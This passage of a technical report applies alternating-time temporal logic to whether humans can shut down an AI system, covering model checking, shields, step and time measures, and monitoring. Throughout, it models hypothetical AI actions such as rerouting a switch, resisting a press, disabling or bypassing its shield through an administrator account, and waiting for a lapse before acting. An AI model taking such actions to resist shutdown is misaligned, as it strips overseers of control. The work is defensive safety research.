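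The standard semantics describes a change of shift without a handover, where whoever has to shut the AI down starts with no knowledge of what happened before but remembers everything from then on. It is the better model for an organisation that keeps no records or has no continuity of staff. In the two-switch example, the person who saw the open panel may have left months before anyone needs the switch. Truly perfect recall suits a team whose members stay, or whose records are complete and always at hand. Bulling and colleagues also consider it the right semantics for agents who are supposed to memorise their observations, despite its drawbacks.

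The choice may not matter for some formulas. If no ability operator in a formula is under a negation, as in persistent and maintainable shutdown ability, giving the agents more memory can never make the formula false, because they can ignore what they remember. A modeller can therefore first check the formula for memoryless strategies and subjective ability, which also takes the least computation. If it is true, it remains true for both kinds of recall. This argument doesn't work for ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, because giving the humans less memory makes the negated part easier to satisfy.

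Vester's *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (2013) adds versions with bounded memory, between no memory and perfect memory, to the usual variants of ATL. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares strategies that depend on a fixed number of observations with strategies carried out by a finite-state device, and shows that such a device can imitate any strategy of the first kind. In the example with two switches, humans who remember only their last ten observations forget which switch is live if they wait longer than that, but a finite-state memory, such as a note reading "left" or "right", lasts indefinitely. In the setting of the 2026 paper, bounded memory has the same complexity bounds as no memory.

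What the humans observe can also change over time. In *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020), observations belong to strategies, so an agent may follow one strategy with a full view of the system and a later one with a restricted view. A formula could require that operators who normally have a detailed dashboard can still shut the AI down when the dashboard fails.

The model can also include written records. If the state includes a note of which switch is live, and the humans can read it, they can tell L2 from R2. The standard semantics then gives the same truth values as truly perfect recall in the table for w0, even if the humans have no memory of their own.

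The AI may be able to tamper with an explicit note. Suppose it has an action that erases the note after the panel has closed. Under perfect recall, the humans would still know which switch is live, because no action in the model can erase their past observations. If in reality their knowledge is only in a log file on a server that the AI can write to, the standard semantics with an explicit note is the safer model, because in it the humans lose their shutdown ability as soon as the AI erases the note.

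## Checking a model and restricting the AI when the check fails

The truth values in the tables so far come from following paths by hand, which is impractical for more than a few states. If the humans always see the current state and may change their plans, a short algorithm can compute these values for any finite model. When persistent shutdown ability is false, the algorithm's intermediate results also show how the humans can lose that ability and which AI actions contribute to this.

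### From one step to many

The algorithm repeats a single operation, Pre. For a coalition C and a set of states Z, Pre(C, Z) is the set of states in which C has actions that put the next state in Z whatever the others do. In the main example, Pre(H, {off}) is {off, s0}, because a press in s0 leads to off in both columns of the table, and the system never leaves off.

Two equivalences reduce longer abilities to this operation. Bulling and colleagues state them for G and U, and the one for F is a special case of the latter:

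- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ is true where φ is already true, or where C can force a next state in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ is true.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ is true where φ is true and C can also force a next state in which ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ is true.

Each equivalence describes a set of states in terms of itself, so more than one set may fit. For ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, both {off, s0, s1} and the set of all four states fit. The larger set fits because from s2 the humans can force the next state to be s2, which is in the set, even though they never reach off that way. The correct set for F is the smallest one that fits, the *least fixpoint*. For G it is the largest, the *greatest fixpoint*, because the empty set always fits and so would always be the smallest.

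To find these sets, the program starts from the states where φ is true, written [φ], and adds states for F or removes them for G:

```
[⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ] = Pre(C, [φ])

[⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ]:                     [⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ]:
  Z := [φ]                        Z := [φ]
  repeat                          repeat
    old := Z                        old := Z
    Z := old ∪ Pre(C, old)          Z := old ∩ Pre(C, old)
  until Z = old                   until Z = old
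  return Z                        return Z
```

The program evaluates the innermost formula first, so [φ] is available when needed. Each loop ends because the model is finite and the set only grows or only shrinks. The program is a simplified form of the algorithm that Alur and colleagues give for ATL. They took the algorithm's structure from the checkers for CTL and replaced only the one-step operation.

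### Persistent shutdown ability, round by round

For ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, the program first computes the inner formula, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off.

| Round | Set | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| start | {off} | the AI is already off |
| 1 | {off, s0} | a press in s0 leads to off |
| 2 | {off, s0, s1} | restoring in s1 leads to s0 |
| 3 | {off, s0, s1} | nothing leads out of s2 |

If a state is added to the set in round n, the humans need n steps from that state. If the program also stores the action that caused each state to be added, it obtains the strategy "press in s0, restore in s1".

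The outer formula starts from this result. For the empty coalition, Pre(∅, Z) contains the states whose possible next states all lie in Z.

| Round | Set | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| start | {off, s0, s1} | the humans have shutdown ability here |
| 1 | {off, s0} | s1 can lead to s2 |
| 2 | {off} | s0 can lead to s1 |
| 3 | {off} | off leads only to itself |

Persistent shutdown ability is therefore true only in off.

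The outer loop for maintainable shutdown ability starts from {s0, s1}, the states where the AI is running and the humans can force a shutdown. The loop stops immediately because restoring keeps the system in this set from either state.

### Reading off a counterexample

The program removed s0 because it can lead to s1, and it removed s1 because it can lead to s2, where the humans have no ability to shut the AI down. Following these removals gives the path s0, s1, s2. This path is enough to refute a claim about all later times because, as Goranko and colleagues point out, nothing after the first violation can undo it.

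The path alone does not explain why s2 is a bad state. *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2016) defines truth through a game that makes the whole argument explicit. One player, Eloise, defends a formula, and the other, Abelard, attacks it. At each step the defender chooses actions for the coalition in the brackets, and then the attacker chooses actions for all the other agents.

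The game for persistent shutdown ability in s0 begins with an empty coalition, so Abelard chooses all the actions. He moves the system to s1 and then to s2, stops there, and challenges Eloise to defend ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off. She now acts for the humans and he acts for the AI. She has to reach off in finitely many steps, but the system never leaves s2, so she loses.

A formula that starts with ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ usually has no single path as a counterexample, because Eloise chooses for the humans first and Abelard's reply depends on her choice. For example, maintainable shutdown ability is false in s0 without the restore action. If Eloise presses, Abelard points out that the AI is off, and if she waits, he reroutes. The counterexample is a list of replies, one for each thing the humans might do. In the earlier example with two cables, one fixed plan for the AI can't replace this list, because Abelard attacks whichever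 cable Eloise has left unguarded.

The path s0, s1, s2 depends on actions by both the humans and the AI, so a designer can block it by changing what the humans do or what the AI can do.

### The cost of a check

Alur and colleagues show that a program can check an ATL formula in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. The main example has 24 transitions because each of its four states has six combinations of actions.

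The loops above exceed this bound if they scan the whole table in every round. Alur and colleagues turn the simultaneous game into one where the coalition moves and then the others respond, by adding an intermediate state for every choice the coalition has. For H in the main example, this adds twelve states, such as "s0, and the humans have pressed". A program can then solve the resulting game in linear time by looking at each transition only once, when the state it leads to changes status.

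The bound can still be very large because m, the number of transitions, can be exponential in the number of agents, as Laroussinie and colleagues note. If twenty copies of an AI system each choose between two actions, every state has more than a million combinations. A modeller can avoid listing them by storing the transition rule as a Boolean formula, but Laroussinie and colleagues show that checking ATL is then Δ₃ᴾ-complete. Polynomial time is then enough if the program can consult a solver for questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" Computing Pre for a single state is a question of this form.

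The number of states is a separate problem, since thirty on/off variables give over a billion of them. *Symbolic* checkers avoid listing states individually by representing a set of them as a Boolean expression. For example, the set of all states in which the switch is connected may need only one variable. Checkers usually store these expressions as ordered binary decision diagrams, a compressed form of truth tables. This often makes large models manageable, but it doesn't remove the worst case.

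### Tools

MOCHA was the first tool to implement Alur and colleagues' approach. It checks ATL symbolically for models written in a language called Reactive Modules. By 2025 the usual tool for ATL was MCMAS, a checker for multi-agent systems. Separate versions of MCMAS handle Strategy Logic and its one-goal fragment, and ATL*AS handles ATL*. The shutdown formulas in this section need only plain ATL.

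Tools differ in the strategies they allow, so it is sensible to test one on small models with known answers before using it on a large model. One good test is the switch that depends on compliance, whose running state, t0, lets the AI comply with a press or resist it. If a tool finds ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off true in t0, it is treating the AI's strategy as binding. Another good test is the main example with s0 and s1 made to look alike. If a tool finds ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off true in s1, it is either ignoring the limit on observation or giving the humans memory.

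Modellers often do not know whether the AI has a certain action. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, extend ATL* to more than two truth values, so that a check can also return "unknown" or "the evidence is inconsistent". They translate the question into ordinary checks, which an existing tool such as MCMAS can run. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of truth values. No model-independent translation works for their whole language, so they also give one that depends on the model.

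Suppose nobody knows whether the AI can reroute in s1. Because only one action is uncertain, two ordinary checks cover both cases. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in s0 in both models, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the result. Persistent shutdown ability is false in s0 if the AI can reroute in s1 and true if it cannot, so the result is "unknown", and it is worth finding out whether the AI can reroute there.

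### Changing the model to make the formula true

The counterexample suggests several repairs, which have different effects on the immediate version of the formula, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off. That version requires that humans can always shut the AI down in one step.

| Change to the main example | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off in s0 | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off in s0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | false | false |
| the AI may not reroute in s1 | true | false |
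| the AI may not reroute in s0 | true | true |
| the humans must always restore in s1 | true | false |
| restoring also works in s2 and leads to s1 | true | false |

If the AI is not allowed to reroute in s1, the system can no longer reach s2 from s0 or s1. The outer loop starts from {off, s0, s1} and removes nothing, so persistent shutdown ability is true in all three states. The immediate version is still false in s0, because the AI can move the system to s1, where the humans need two steps. The restriction has to apply one state earlier to make it true.

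A standing order to restore in s1 achieves persistent shutdown ability without restricting the AI, but only if the operators follow the order every time. Making the connection repairable in s2 works regardless of how the operators or the AI behave, and is probably the best repair where engineers can build it.

Adding an assumption can also make a formula true. Alur and colleagues define a version of ATL that excludes courses of events in which a player unfairly neglects some action. In their railway example, the train can ensure that it enters the gate if a controller who has infinitely many opportunities to grant entry must grant it infinitely often.

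The corresponding assumption for t0 is that the AI cannot resist forever. Humans who press at every step are then sure to succeed eventually, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off becomes true. But the off switch then depends on the AI's good behaviour, which the formula was meant to avoid. The assumption is more reasonable for a network that loses some shutdown signals but not all of them. Checking also takes more computation under such assumptions. The problem is PSPACE-complete with arbitrary fairness constraints, though it stays polynomial if the number of constraints is bounded.

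### The least restrictive rule

In the main example, it is easy to see which action to forbid. For a larger model, a program can find the restriction as follows:

1. Compute the set Z of states where ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true.
2. Compute the set W of states where ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true, starting the loop for G from Z.
3. In each state of W, allow an AI action if all its possible results, over everything the humans might do, are in W. Forbid the others.

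In the main example, Z and W are both {off, s0, s1}. Working in s0 can lead to s0 or off, and rerouting there can lead to s0, s1 or off, so the rule allows both. Working in s1 can lead to s0 or s1, so the rule allows that too. Rerouting in s1 can lead to s2, so it is the only action the rule forbids.

The rule always leaves the AI at least one action, because a state belongs to W only if the AI has an action there whose results all stay in W. The rule also ensures that the humans can force a shutdown at every point along any path from a state in W, because the path stays in W and therefore in Z.

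No other rule that keeps the system in Z is more permissive. If a rule allowed an action that could lead from W to a state outside W, the AI would have no strategy from that state that is sure to keep the system in Z. The system could then leave Z even if the AI followed the rule. The AI can therefore guarantee completing any task under the least restrictive rule that it can guarantee completing under another rule that keeps the system in Z.

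Forbidding only the actions that could lead straight out of Z can leave the AI with no allowed action later. Suppose the connection in s1 also decays by itself, so that if the humans wait there, the next state is s2 even if the AI works. The humans still have shutdown ability in s1, because they can restore at once. But no AI action in s1 is safe, since the humans might wait. The rule would therefore allow rerouting in s0 and then allow no action in s1. The loop for G removes s1 in its first round, so W is {off, s0}, and the rule based on W forbids rerouting in s0.

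If s0 is outside W, no such restriction helps, and the designers have to change what the humans can do or how the system works. For the immediate version, the same procedure with ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off gives W = {off, s0} and again forbids rerouting in s0. The procedure takes one ordinary ATL check and one more pass through the transition table.

### Social laws

Researchers on multi-agent systems call a rule that forbids certain actions in certain states a *social law*, by analogy with rules such as driving on one side of the road. Van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge express the objective of a social law as an ATL formula. A law achieves the objective if the formula is true after the forbidden actions are deleted from the model. Testing a given law therefore takes one ordinary model check, but deciding whether any suitable law exists is NP-complete in general.

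The shutdown rule above avoids this problem because Step 1 evaluates the humans' ability against everything the AI could do in the original model, including actions that the rule will later forbid. More systems become repairable if we may also assume that the AI is restricted when the humans press the switch. For example, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false in t0, so the procedure finds no rule, but a law against resisting makes persistent shutdown ability true there.

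There may be no single least restrictive law of this kind. In the system with two off switches, where the AI guards one switch at each step, a law against guarding the left switch gives the humans a sure way to shut the AI down, and so does a law against guarding the right one. The check fails if both actions are allowed, and forbidding both leaves the AI with no action. If choices like this arise in many states and affect one another, a program may have to search a very large number of combinations.

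Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge argue in *Conservative Social Laws* that people are more likely to accept a law that achieves its objective with the smallest change to existing practice. For an AI system, that would favour choosing the law that interferes least with what its users already rely on.

### Enforcing the restriction

Forbidding an action in a model means deleting an entry from a table, but in a real system something has to stop the AI from taking that action. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s using Ramadge and Wonham's theory of *supervisory control*. A supervisor watches a system and disables some of its actions, but it cannot disable others, which are called uncontrollable. In the procedure above, the humans' actions are uncontrollable, so the rule has to cover all of them.

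In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a similar component is called a *shield*. At each step it looks up the actions permitted in the current state. If the AI proposes one of them, the shield lets it through. Otherwise it substitutes a permitted action. In the main example, if the AI tries to reroute in s1, the shield replaces that action with working.

The shield needs the current state as input. If it cannot distinguish s0 from s1, it must forbid rerouting in both. This restricts the AI more than persistent shutdown ability requires, but it also makes the immediate version true in s0.

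If the shield fails, the outcome depends on the rule it was enforcing. Under the least restrictive rule, the humans have shutdown ability against an unrestricted AI in every state the system can reach. If the shield fails in s1 and the humans notice at once, they can still restore and then press. Under the law against resisting in t0, the AI can resist every press once the shield fails.

If the AI can disable its shield, the model needs extra states to represent this. Let s0′ and s1′ be copies of s0 and s1 in which the shield is off, and let the AI have an action in s0 that leads to s0′ unless the humans press at that moment. Persistent shutdown ability is then false again because of the path s0, s0′, s1′, s2.

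Without further changes, the procedure gives a misleading answer on this model. It allows the AI to disable the shield, because the AI could still choose to behave well afterwards, and it forbids rerouting in s1′, where nothing is left to enforce the prohibition. The modeller has to treat the AI's actions as uncontrollable wherever the shield is off. The loop then removes s1′, because it can lead to s2, and then s0′, because it can lead to s1′. The resulting rule forbids disabling the shield in s0. The shield can enforce this rule only if it checks every attempt to disable it. If the AI can bypass the shield, for example by using the account of an administrator who can switch it off, the restricted model no longer describes the system.

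## Measuring a gradual loss of shutdown ability

Even with a shield in place, the humans can become less able to shut the AI down. The shield may fail, or an update may give the AI actions that are not in the model. The operators would want to notice this while they can still act, but the formulas so far are of limited use for that because each is either true or false in a state.

Along the path s0, s1, s2, the formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true, true and false, so it changes only when the loss is complete. Maintainable shutdown ability changes at the same moment. Persistent shutdown ability is false in all three states, so checking it in s0 reveals the danger before anything has happened, but it doesn't distinguish a state where the switch works from one where the humans have lost control for good. Only the immediate version, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off, changes between s0 and s1, and it is false both when shutdown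 is delayed by one step and when the ability is permanently lost.

### Counting steps

A deadline gives a finer scale. Let ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k off mean that the humans can force the AI off within k steps. ATL needs no new operator for this, because nested next-step abilities express it:

- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤0 off is the same as off.
- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k+1 off is the same as off ∨ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k off.

The *steps to shutdown* of a state is the smallest k for which ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤k off is true there, or infinity if no such k exists. An ordinary check of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off already computes this number, because it is the round in which the checking loop adds the state to its set.

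Goranko and colleagues obtain the same number from a version of their game in which the player trying to reach a goal must first announce a time limit. The *winning time label* of a state is the smallest limit with which that player can win. They prove that it is also the smallest limit with which the opponent cannot stop that player from winning. In s1 the label is 2, so an AI that sees each human move before it chooses its own can be sure of staying on for one step but not for two.

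Another measure is the *steps to loss*, the smallest number of steps in which the system can reach a state where the humans have no shutdown ability. It is the smallest k for which ⟨⟨H, AI⟩⟩F≤k ¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true. The outer loop for persistent shutdown ability computes it. The loop removes s1 in round 1 and s0 in round 2, so their steps to loss are 1 and 2.

| Measure | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
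| Shutdown ability | true | true | false |
| Persistent shutdown ability | false | false | false |
| Steps to shutdown | 1 | 2 | infinite |
| Steps to loss | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers need not change together. If a press worked as well in s1 as in s0, steps to shutdown would be 1, 1 and infinite, which gives no warning of the loss, while steps to loss would still be 2, 1 and 0.

All this assumes that the humans see the current state. If s0 and s1 look the same to them, the quickest plan that works from either is "restore, then press". The number of steps to shutdown is then 2 in both states and does not change when the AI reroutes. The nested definition also fails, because after the humans have restored, the inner formula requires a press that works in every state they consider possible. Those states still include s1, since histories do not record actions. Under limited observation, it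 is better to define the deadline through a single uniform strategy that reaches off within k steps on every path.

### Hours instead of steps

Steps are a poor measure of time if a press takes a minute and a repair takes a day. *Timed ATL* (André, Petrucci and colleagues, 2019) studies an extension of ATL in which every transition has a positive whole-number duration and formulas can contain time limits. Its running example is an online service. One formula means that a user can get the service within t time units, and another means that an attacker can keep everyone else from using it for that long. The shutdown counterparts are ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤t off, which means that the humans can shut the AI down within t units, and ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G≤t ¬off, which means that the AI can prevent shutdown for t units.

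Suppose a press in s0 takes one hour and a restoration in s1 takes eight. Shutdown then takes one hour from s0 and nine hours from s1, although the number of steps only rises from one to two. A requirement that the humans can always stop the AI within four hours fails as soon as the system enters s1.

Checking such formulas takes polynomial time if the limits use only "at most" and "at least", but is EXPTIME-complete if a formula may also require something at an exact time. André and colleagues also show that without exact times, a strategy needs at most two actions per state, switching from one to the other after a set number of visits. For example, the humans may want to let the AI run for at least ten steps and then shut it down, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩(¬off U≥10 off). From s0 they can restore nine times and press on the tenth visit.

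Time limits matter because the humans have to notice that they are losing the ability to shut the AI down, and respond before it is gone. André and colleagues borrow a distinction from computer security between protection time, detection time and reaction time. They cite a 2015 study in which organisations failed to detect attacks for more than 225 days on average, and a 2016 report in which most break-ins took minutes and the response typically took days. In the main example, steps to loss corresponds to protection time. If detection and reaction together take longer than that, the humans cannot rely on repairing the connection after the AI has started to reroute.

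The choice of time step can hide this race. In the model of André and colleagues, each combination of actions has one duration, so the AI makes only one move during an eight-hour repair. If the AI can act every minute, the modeller has to split the repair into smaller steps. Suppose the repair in s1 takes two steps and the AI can finish rerouting between them. The humans then have no shutdown ability in s1, and steps to loss in s0 falls from 2 to 1. Monitoring and prompt repair are no longer enough, and the humans have to restore at every step.

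*Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (Arias, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) avoids a fixed time step by giving each agent clocks that run continuously. In one version of the models, the agents move separately and synchronise only through joint actions. For memoryless agents with limited observation, checking the logic is no harder than checking the timed version of CTL. The paper tests this case on a small example with an existing tool, IMITATOR. The problem is undecidable for agents with perfect recall and limited observation.

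### A delay that grows without limit

Persistent shutdown ability can hold even as shutdown takes longer and longer. For example, a model could have an endless chain of states r0, r1, r2 and so on. In state rk, the AI has k backup systems that the humans must dismantle one at a time before the off switch works. Dismantling one leads from rk to the previous state, and pressing the switch in r0 leads to off, whatever the AI does. If the humans wait, the AI may add another backup system, which leads to the next state.

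From rk, a shutdown takes k+1 steps. Every state reachable from r0 is either off or in the chain, so the humans can force a shutdown from all of them, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true. Steps to loss is therefore infinite. But after a thousand steps of waiting, a shutdown may take 1,001 steps and could come too late to be useful.

Requiring shutdown within a fixed deadline rules out this gradual loss. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F≤10 off is false in r0 because ten steps of waiting can lead to r10, from which a shutdown takes eleven steps. The same argument works for any other deadline. Researchers in temporal logic call "eventually" *prompt* if one bound on the waiting time covers all courses of events, and no such bound exists here.

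Requiring the humans to name a time limit for shutdown doesn't reveal a gradual loss of shutdown ability if they may name it late. Goranko and colleagues define a semantics in which players must always announce a finite number of steps in advance. They compare it to a for-loop and the usual semantics to a while-loop. But for persistent shutdown ability, the attacker first moves the system along the chain, and the defender announces her limit only when she must defend ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off. In r1000 she announces 1,001 and wins. Goranko and colleagues prove that their semantics agrees with standard ATL whenever each state has only finitely many possible next states, as in this chain.

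The two differ in one of their examples, where an agent picks any whole number in its first move, and that number determines how long it takes to reach the goal. In a shutdown version, an AI could start any number of processes in one step, and the humans would then stop them one by one. The humans are certain to finish, but they cannot guarantee a deadline beforehand. If the AI knows the deadline, it can start more processes than the humans have time to stop, although no single number of processes is enough for every deadline.

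A finite model cannot contain an endless chain. If it has n states, then from any state where the humans can force a shutdown, they can do so within n−1 steps, because each round of the loop adds at least one state. But if a modeller cuts the chain off at r100, the longest delay is 101 steps only because of the cut. To check for this, the modeller can enlarge the model and see whether the longest delay grows.

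### Losing one means of shutdown at a time

Suppose there are three means of shutdown: a software command, the power supply and the account through which the AI rents its servers. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off remains true until the last of them fails. To detect the earlier failures, let off₁, off₂ and off₃ be propositions that are true if the AI is off because the humans used the command, the power supply or the account. The requirement for each means i is then

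⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(off ∨ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F offᵢ)

The formulas need "off ∨" because once the humans have cut the power, they can no longer stop the AI through the account. Writing three formulas instead of one shows which means is at risk. The number of means that work in a state, from three down to none, also measures erosion, and each means has its own number of steps to shutdown.

The number of means of shutdown can be misleading if they share a weakness. If the command, the power controls and the account all depend on one network, an AI that can take down the network can remove all three in a single step, so steps to loss is 1, the same as with only one switch.

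There are also *graded* versions of ATL, mentioned in *Robust Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Murano, Neider and Zimmermann, 2023), which count strategies and can check whether a coalition has redundant winning ones. Counting strategies is not quite the same as counting means of shutdown. "Press now" and "wait, then press" may be different strategies, but they rely on the same switch, so both fail if it breaks.

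Murano and colleagues also describe a fuzzy version, in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1. This would suit an AI that runs on many machines. If the value of "stopped" is the share of machines the humans have turned off, then a value of 0.9 for ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F stopped means that the humans can force a state in which 90% of the machines are off. Murano and colleagues consider it very hard in practice, and perhaps impossible, to give basic facts meaningful values of this kind. The share of machines turned off is easy enough to measure, but whether turning off 90% of them is nearly a shutdown depends on whether the other 10% can restart the rest.

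### Temporary lapses

Their own logic, robust ATL, leaves basic facts either true or false and grades how badly "always" fails. For a fact p, the five values correspond to

- p is always true;
- p is true at all but finitely many moments;
- p is true infinitely often;
- p is true at least once;
- p is never true.

The value of an ability formula is the best that the coalition can guarantee on every path. For example, the formula ¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off requires that the AI is running and the humans can turn it off in one step. In s0 of the main example, the humans can guarantee that this is always true by restoring at every step. In s1 they can guarantee it at all but finitely many moments, because one restoration returns the system to s0. In s2 it is never true. The same formula therefore has different values for a working switch, a temporary lapse and a permanent loss.

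Checking robust ATL takes polynomial time, as for ordinary ATL. Negation removes the grades, because the negation of anything short of "always" is simply true, so a requirement has to be written in positive form to keep them. The grades measure how often the option lapses, not how long a shutdown takes, so persistent shutdown ability has the top value in the endless chain.

The larger logic, robust ATL*, can compare how badly a guarantee fails with how badly the assumption behind it fails. Murano and colleagues want small violations of an assumption to lead only to small violations of the goal. For shutdown, the assumption could be that the operators inspect the connection at every step, and the goal could be that the switch always works at once. If the operators missed finitely many inspections, the requirement would allow finitely many moments when the switch doesn't work at once, but not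 a permanent loss of immediate shutdown.

### Small risks over a long time

The models so far involve no chance. Probabilistic versions of ATL attach probabilities to transitions and a probability threshold to the goal. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.99[F off] means that the humans have a strategy that turns the AI off with at least 99% probability, whatever the AI does.

A threshold that looks strict can still allow a gradual loss. Suppose that each month, whatever anybody does, there is a 1% chance that the humans permanently lose the ability to shut the AI down. With steps of one month, the formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩P≥0.99[X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off] means that this ability has at least a 99% chance of lasting through the coming month. The formula is true every month until the ability is lost. But the chance that the ability lasts falls below one half after 69 months and is about 30% (0.99^120) after 120 months.

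If humans face the same risk each month of losing the ability to shut the AI down, the chance that they keep it forever is zero, so the probabilistic version of persistent shutdown ability is false for any threshold above zero. The formula therefore needs a time limit. For example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩P≥0.99[G≤120⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off] requires at least a 99% chance that humans keep the ability for 120 months, which holds only if the monthly risk is at most about 0.008%, or one in 12,000.

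If the humans have a 50% chance each month of repairing the loss, they can shut the AI down in about 98% of months in the long run, but the chance of ten years without an interruption in that ability is still only 30%. The 98% is reassuring if the need for a shutdown arises at random, but the 30% is more relevant if the AI waits for an interruption before it does something dangerous.

Probabilities also help where neither side can guarantee an outcome. If there are two off switches and the AI guards one at each step, humans who pick a switch at random each time are almost certain to shut it down within ten steps. In the example with two cables, random choices favour the AI. If it attacks a random cable at every step and the humans want to leave it running, their ability to shut it down survives each step with a probability of one half, and ten steps with a probability of less than 0.1%.

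The logic must allow random strategies to give these results, because memoryless humans who cannot randomise would have to press the same switch every time. In *Probabilistic Timed ATL*, Jamroga, Penczek and colleagues (2026) combine probabilities with time limits for memoryless agents with limited observation. The complexity of model checking is between PSPACE and EXPTIME if strategies are deterministic, and in 2EXPTIME if they may be random. They tested the deterministic case by combining IMITATOR with PRISM, a checker for probabilistic systems. Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define PSTCTL, which adds probabilities to the continuous-time logic of Arias and colleagues, and show that checking random strategies is feasible in PSTCTL.

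### Who brings the loss about

When a measure gets worse, the operators need to know where to intervene. Let "lost" label the states where ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false. Three checks distinguish the main cases.

If ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F(off ∨ lost) is true, the AI can force the loss of shutdown ability unless the humans shut it down first. If the humans have maintainable but not persistent shutdown ability, they can lose it only if they fail to protect it.

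To find out whether the loss can happen without any action by the AI, the modeller deletes all the AI's actions except a harmless one, such as "work", and checks ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬lost in the smaller model. The label "lost" has to come from the original model, because recomputing it after the deletion would describe what the humans can do against an AI that never resists.

The results below are for four versions of the main example, all in s0. In the versions with decay, the connection gets worse by one state whenever the humans wait, even if the AI works.

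| Version | Can the humans keep the option open? | Can the AI force them to use it or lose it? | Can they lose it if the AI only works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | no | no |
| No restore action | no | yes | no |
| Decay | yes | no | yes |
| Decay and no restore action | no | yes | yes |

In the original, either an alarm that tells the operators when to restore or a rule that stops the AI from rerouting in s1 is enough. Without the restore action, the designers have to restrict the AI or give the humans a new way to repair the switch. With decay, restricting the AI does not help, and the switch has to be maintained regularly.

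In the last version, the AI can force the humans to choose between shutdown and loss, but only trivially, because they face this choice whatever the AI does. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F(off ∨ lost) is also true there. An expiring certificate for the shutdown command would produce this pattern, and engineers who blamed the AI would look for the fault in the wrong place.

The checks can overlap. In the two-cable example, the first two both fail. A probability is then more informative than another formula about guarantees.

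### Updating the measures

The numbers are only current as long as the model is. The following procedure keeps them up to date:

1. Before deployment, fix a deadline for shutdown and a minimum number of working means.
2. Compute steps to shutdown, steps to loss and the working means for every state of the model, and store them in a table. Where there are estimates of the risks, add the chance of keeping the option over a fixed period.
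3. While the system runs, look up the current state in the table. Moving to another state of the same model does not require a new check.
4. When an update, a new tool or a change of staff alters what anybody can do, amend the model, compute the table again and compare the two versions.
5. If a number has got worse, use the three checks to find the cause. If steps to loss is no longer greater than the time the operators need to notice and respond, shut the AI down before investigating.

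Giving the AI a new action can never make a shutdown faster or move the humans further from losing the option, so shutdown ability has to be checked again whenever the AI gets a new tool. New actions for the humans never slow a shutdown, but an action that dismantles the switch makes persistent shutdown ability false.

Jamroga and colleagues discuss monitoring in their work on many-valued verification. A monitoring program evaluates a formula on the events observed so far. "The reactor will be cooled down at some time" is unknown until the reactor is cooled down, and then becomes true. A claim about all later times stays unknown unless an observed event makes it false. If a log shows that humans have always been able to shut the AI down, the formula requiring that ability at every future time is therefore still unknown, however long the log is.

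They also allow for sources that contradict each other. If the control panel indicates s0 and a technician's report indicates s1, the truth value of "the connection works" is "inconsistent". Until somebody inspects the connection, the cautious choice is to use the worse number in each row of the table, here two steps to shutdown and one step to loss.

Comparing versions of the model also reveals the endless chain in practice. Each version is finite, so persistent shutdown ability may be true in every one of them even as the longest delay grows. If that delay keeps growing, for example from 3 steps to 5 to 9 in successive versions, it will eventually exceed the deadline set in step 1, provided that nobody has raised the deadline.

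## Judging what a verified formula shows about a real AI system

Suppose a developer keeps its model of an AI system up to date, and a checker finds that persistent shutdown ability is true in the current state. A regulator given this result must work out how it relates to other accounts of human control, what could still go wrong while the formula is true, and how well the model matches the system.

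As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an application of ATL or Strategy Logic to AI shutdown. The nearest work is *Human-Artificial Interaction in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), which mentions concurrent game structures and variants of ATL as models of people and AI agents acting together. It notes that such models generally assume agents act rationally with regard to their strategies, and that humans would require logics for agents who can follow several strategies at once. This matters for ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, which assumes that the humans carry out their strategy exactly. A plan that leaves them some room for error, like the one for keeping the option open in the main example, is safer.

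*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) is about using language models to turn plain-language requirements into formulas of this kind. It is not about shutdown, and a reviewer would still have to check that a translated formula has the right coalition in the right place.

### What other definitions of control require

The four corrigibility conditions of Soares and colleagues concern how the AI behaves, while persistent shutdown ability concerns what anyone can bring about, so neither guarantees the other. An AI that refuses every request, lies to its programmers and never repairs anything can satisfy the formula if the humans can always cut its power. An AI that meets all four conditions can still fail it, because a careless operator or a flood might destroy the switch.

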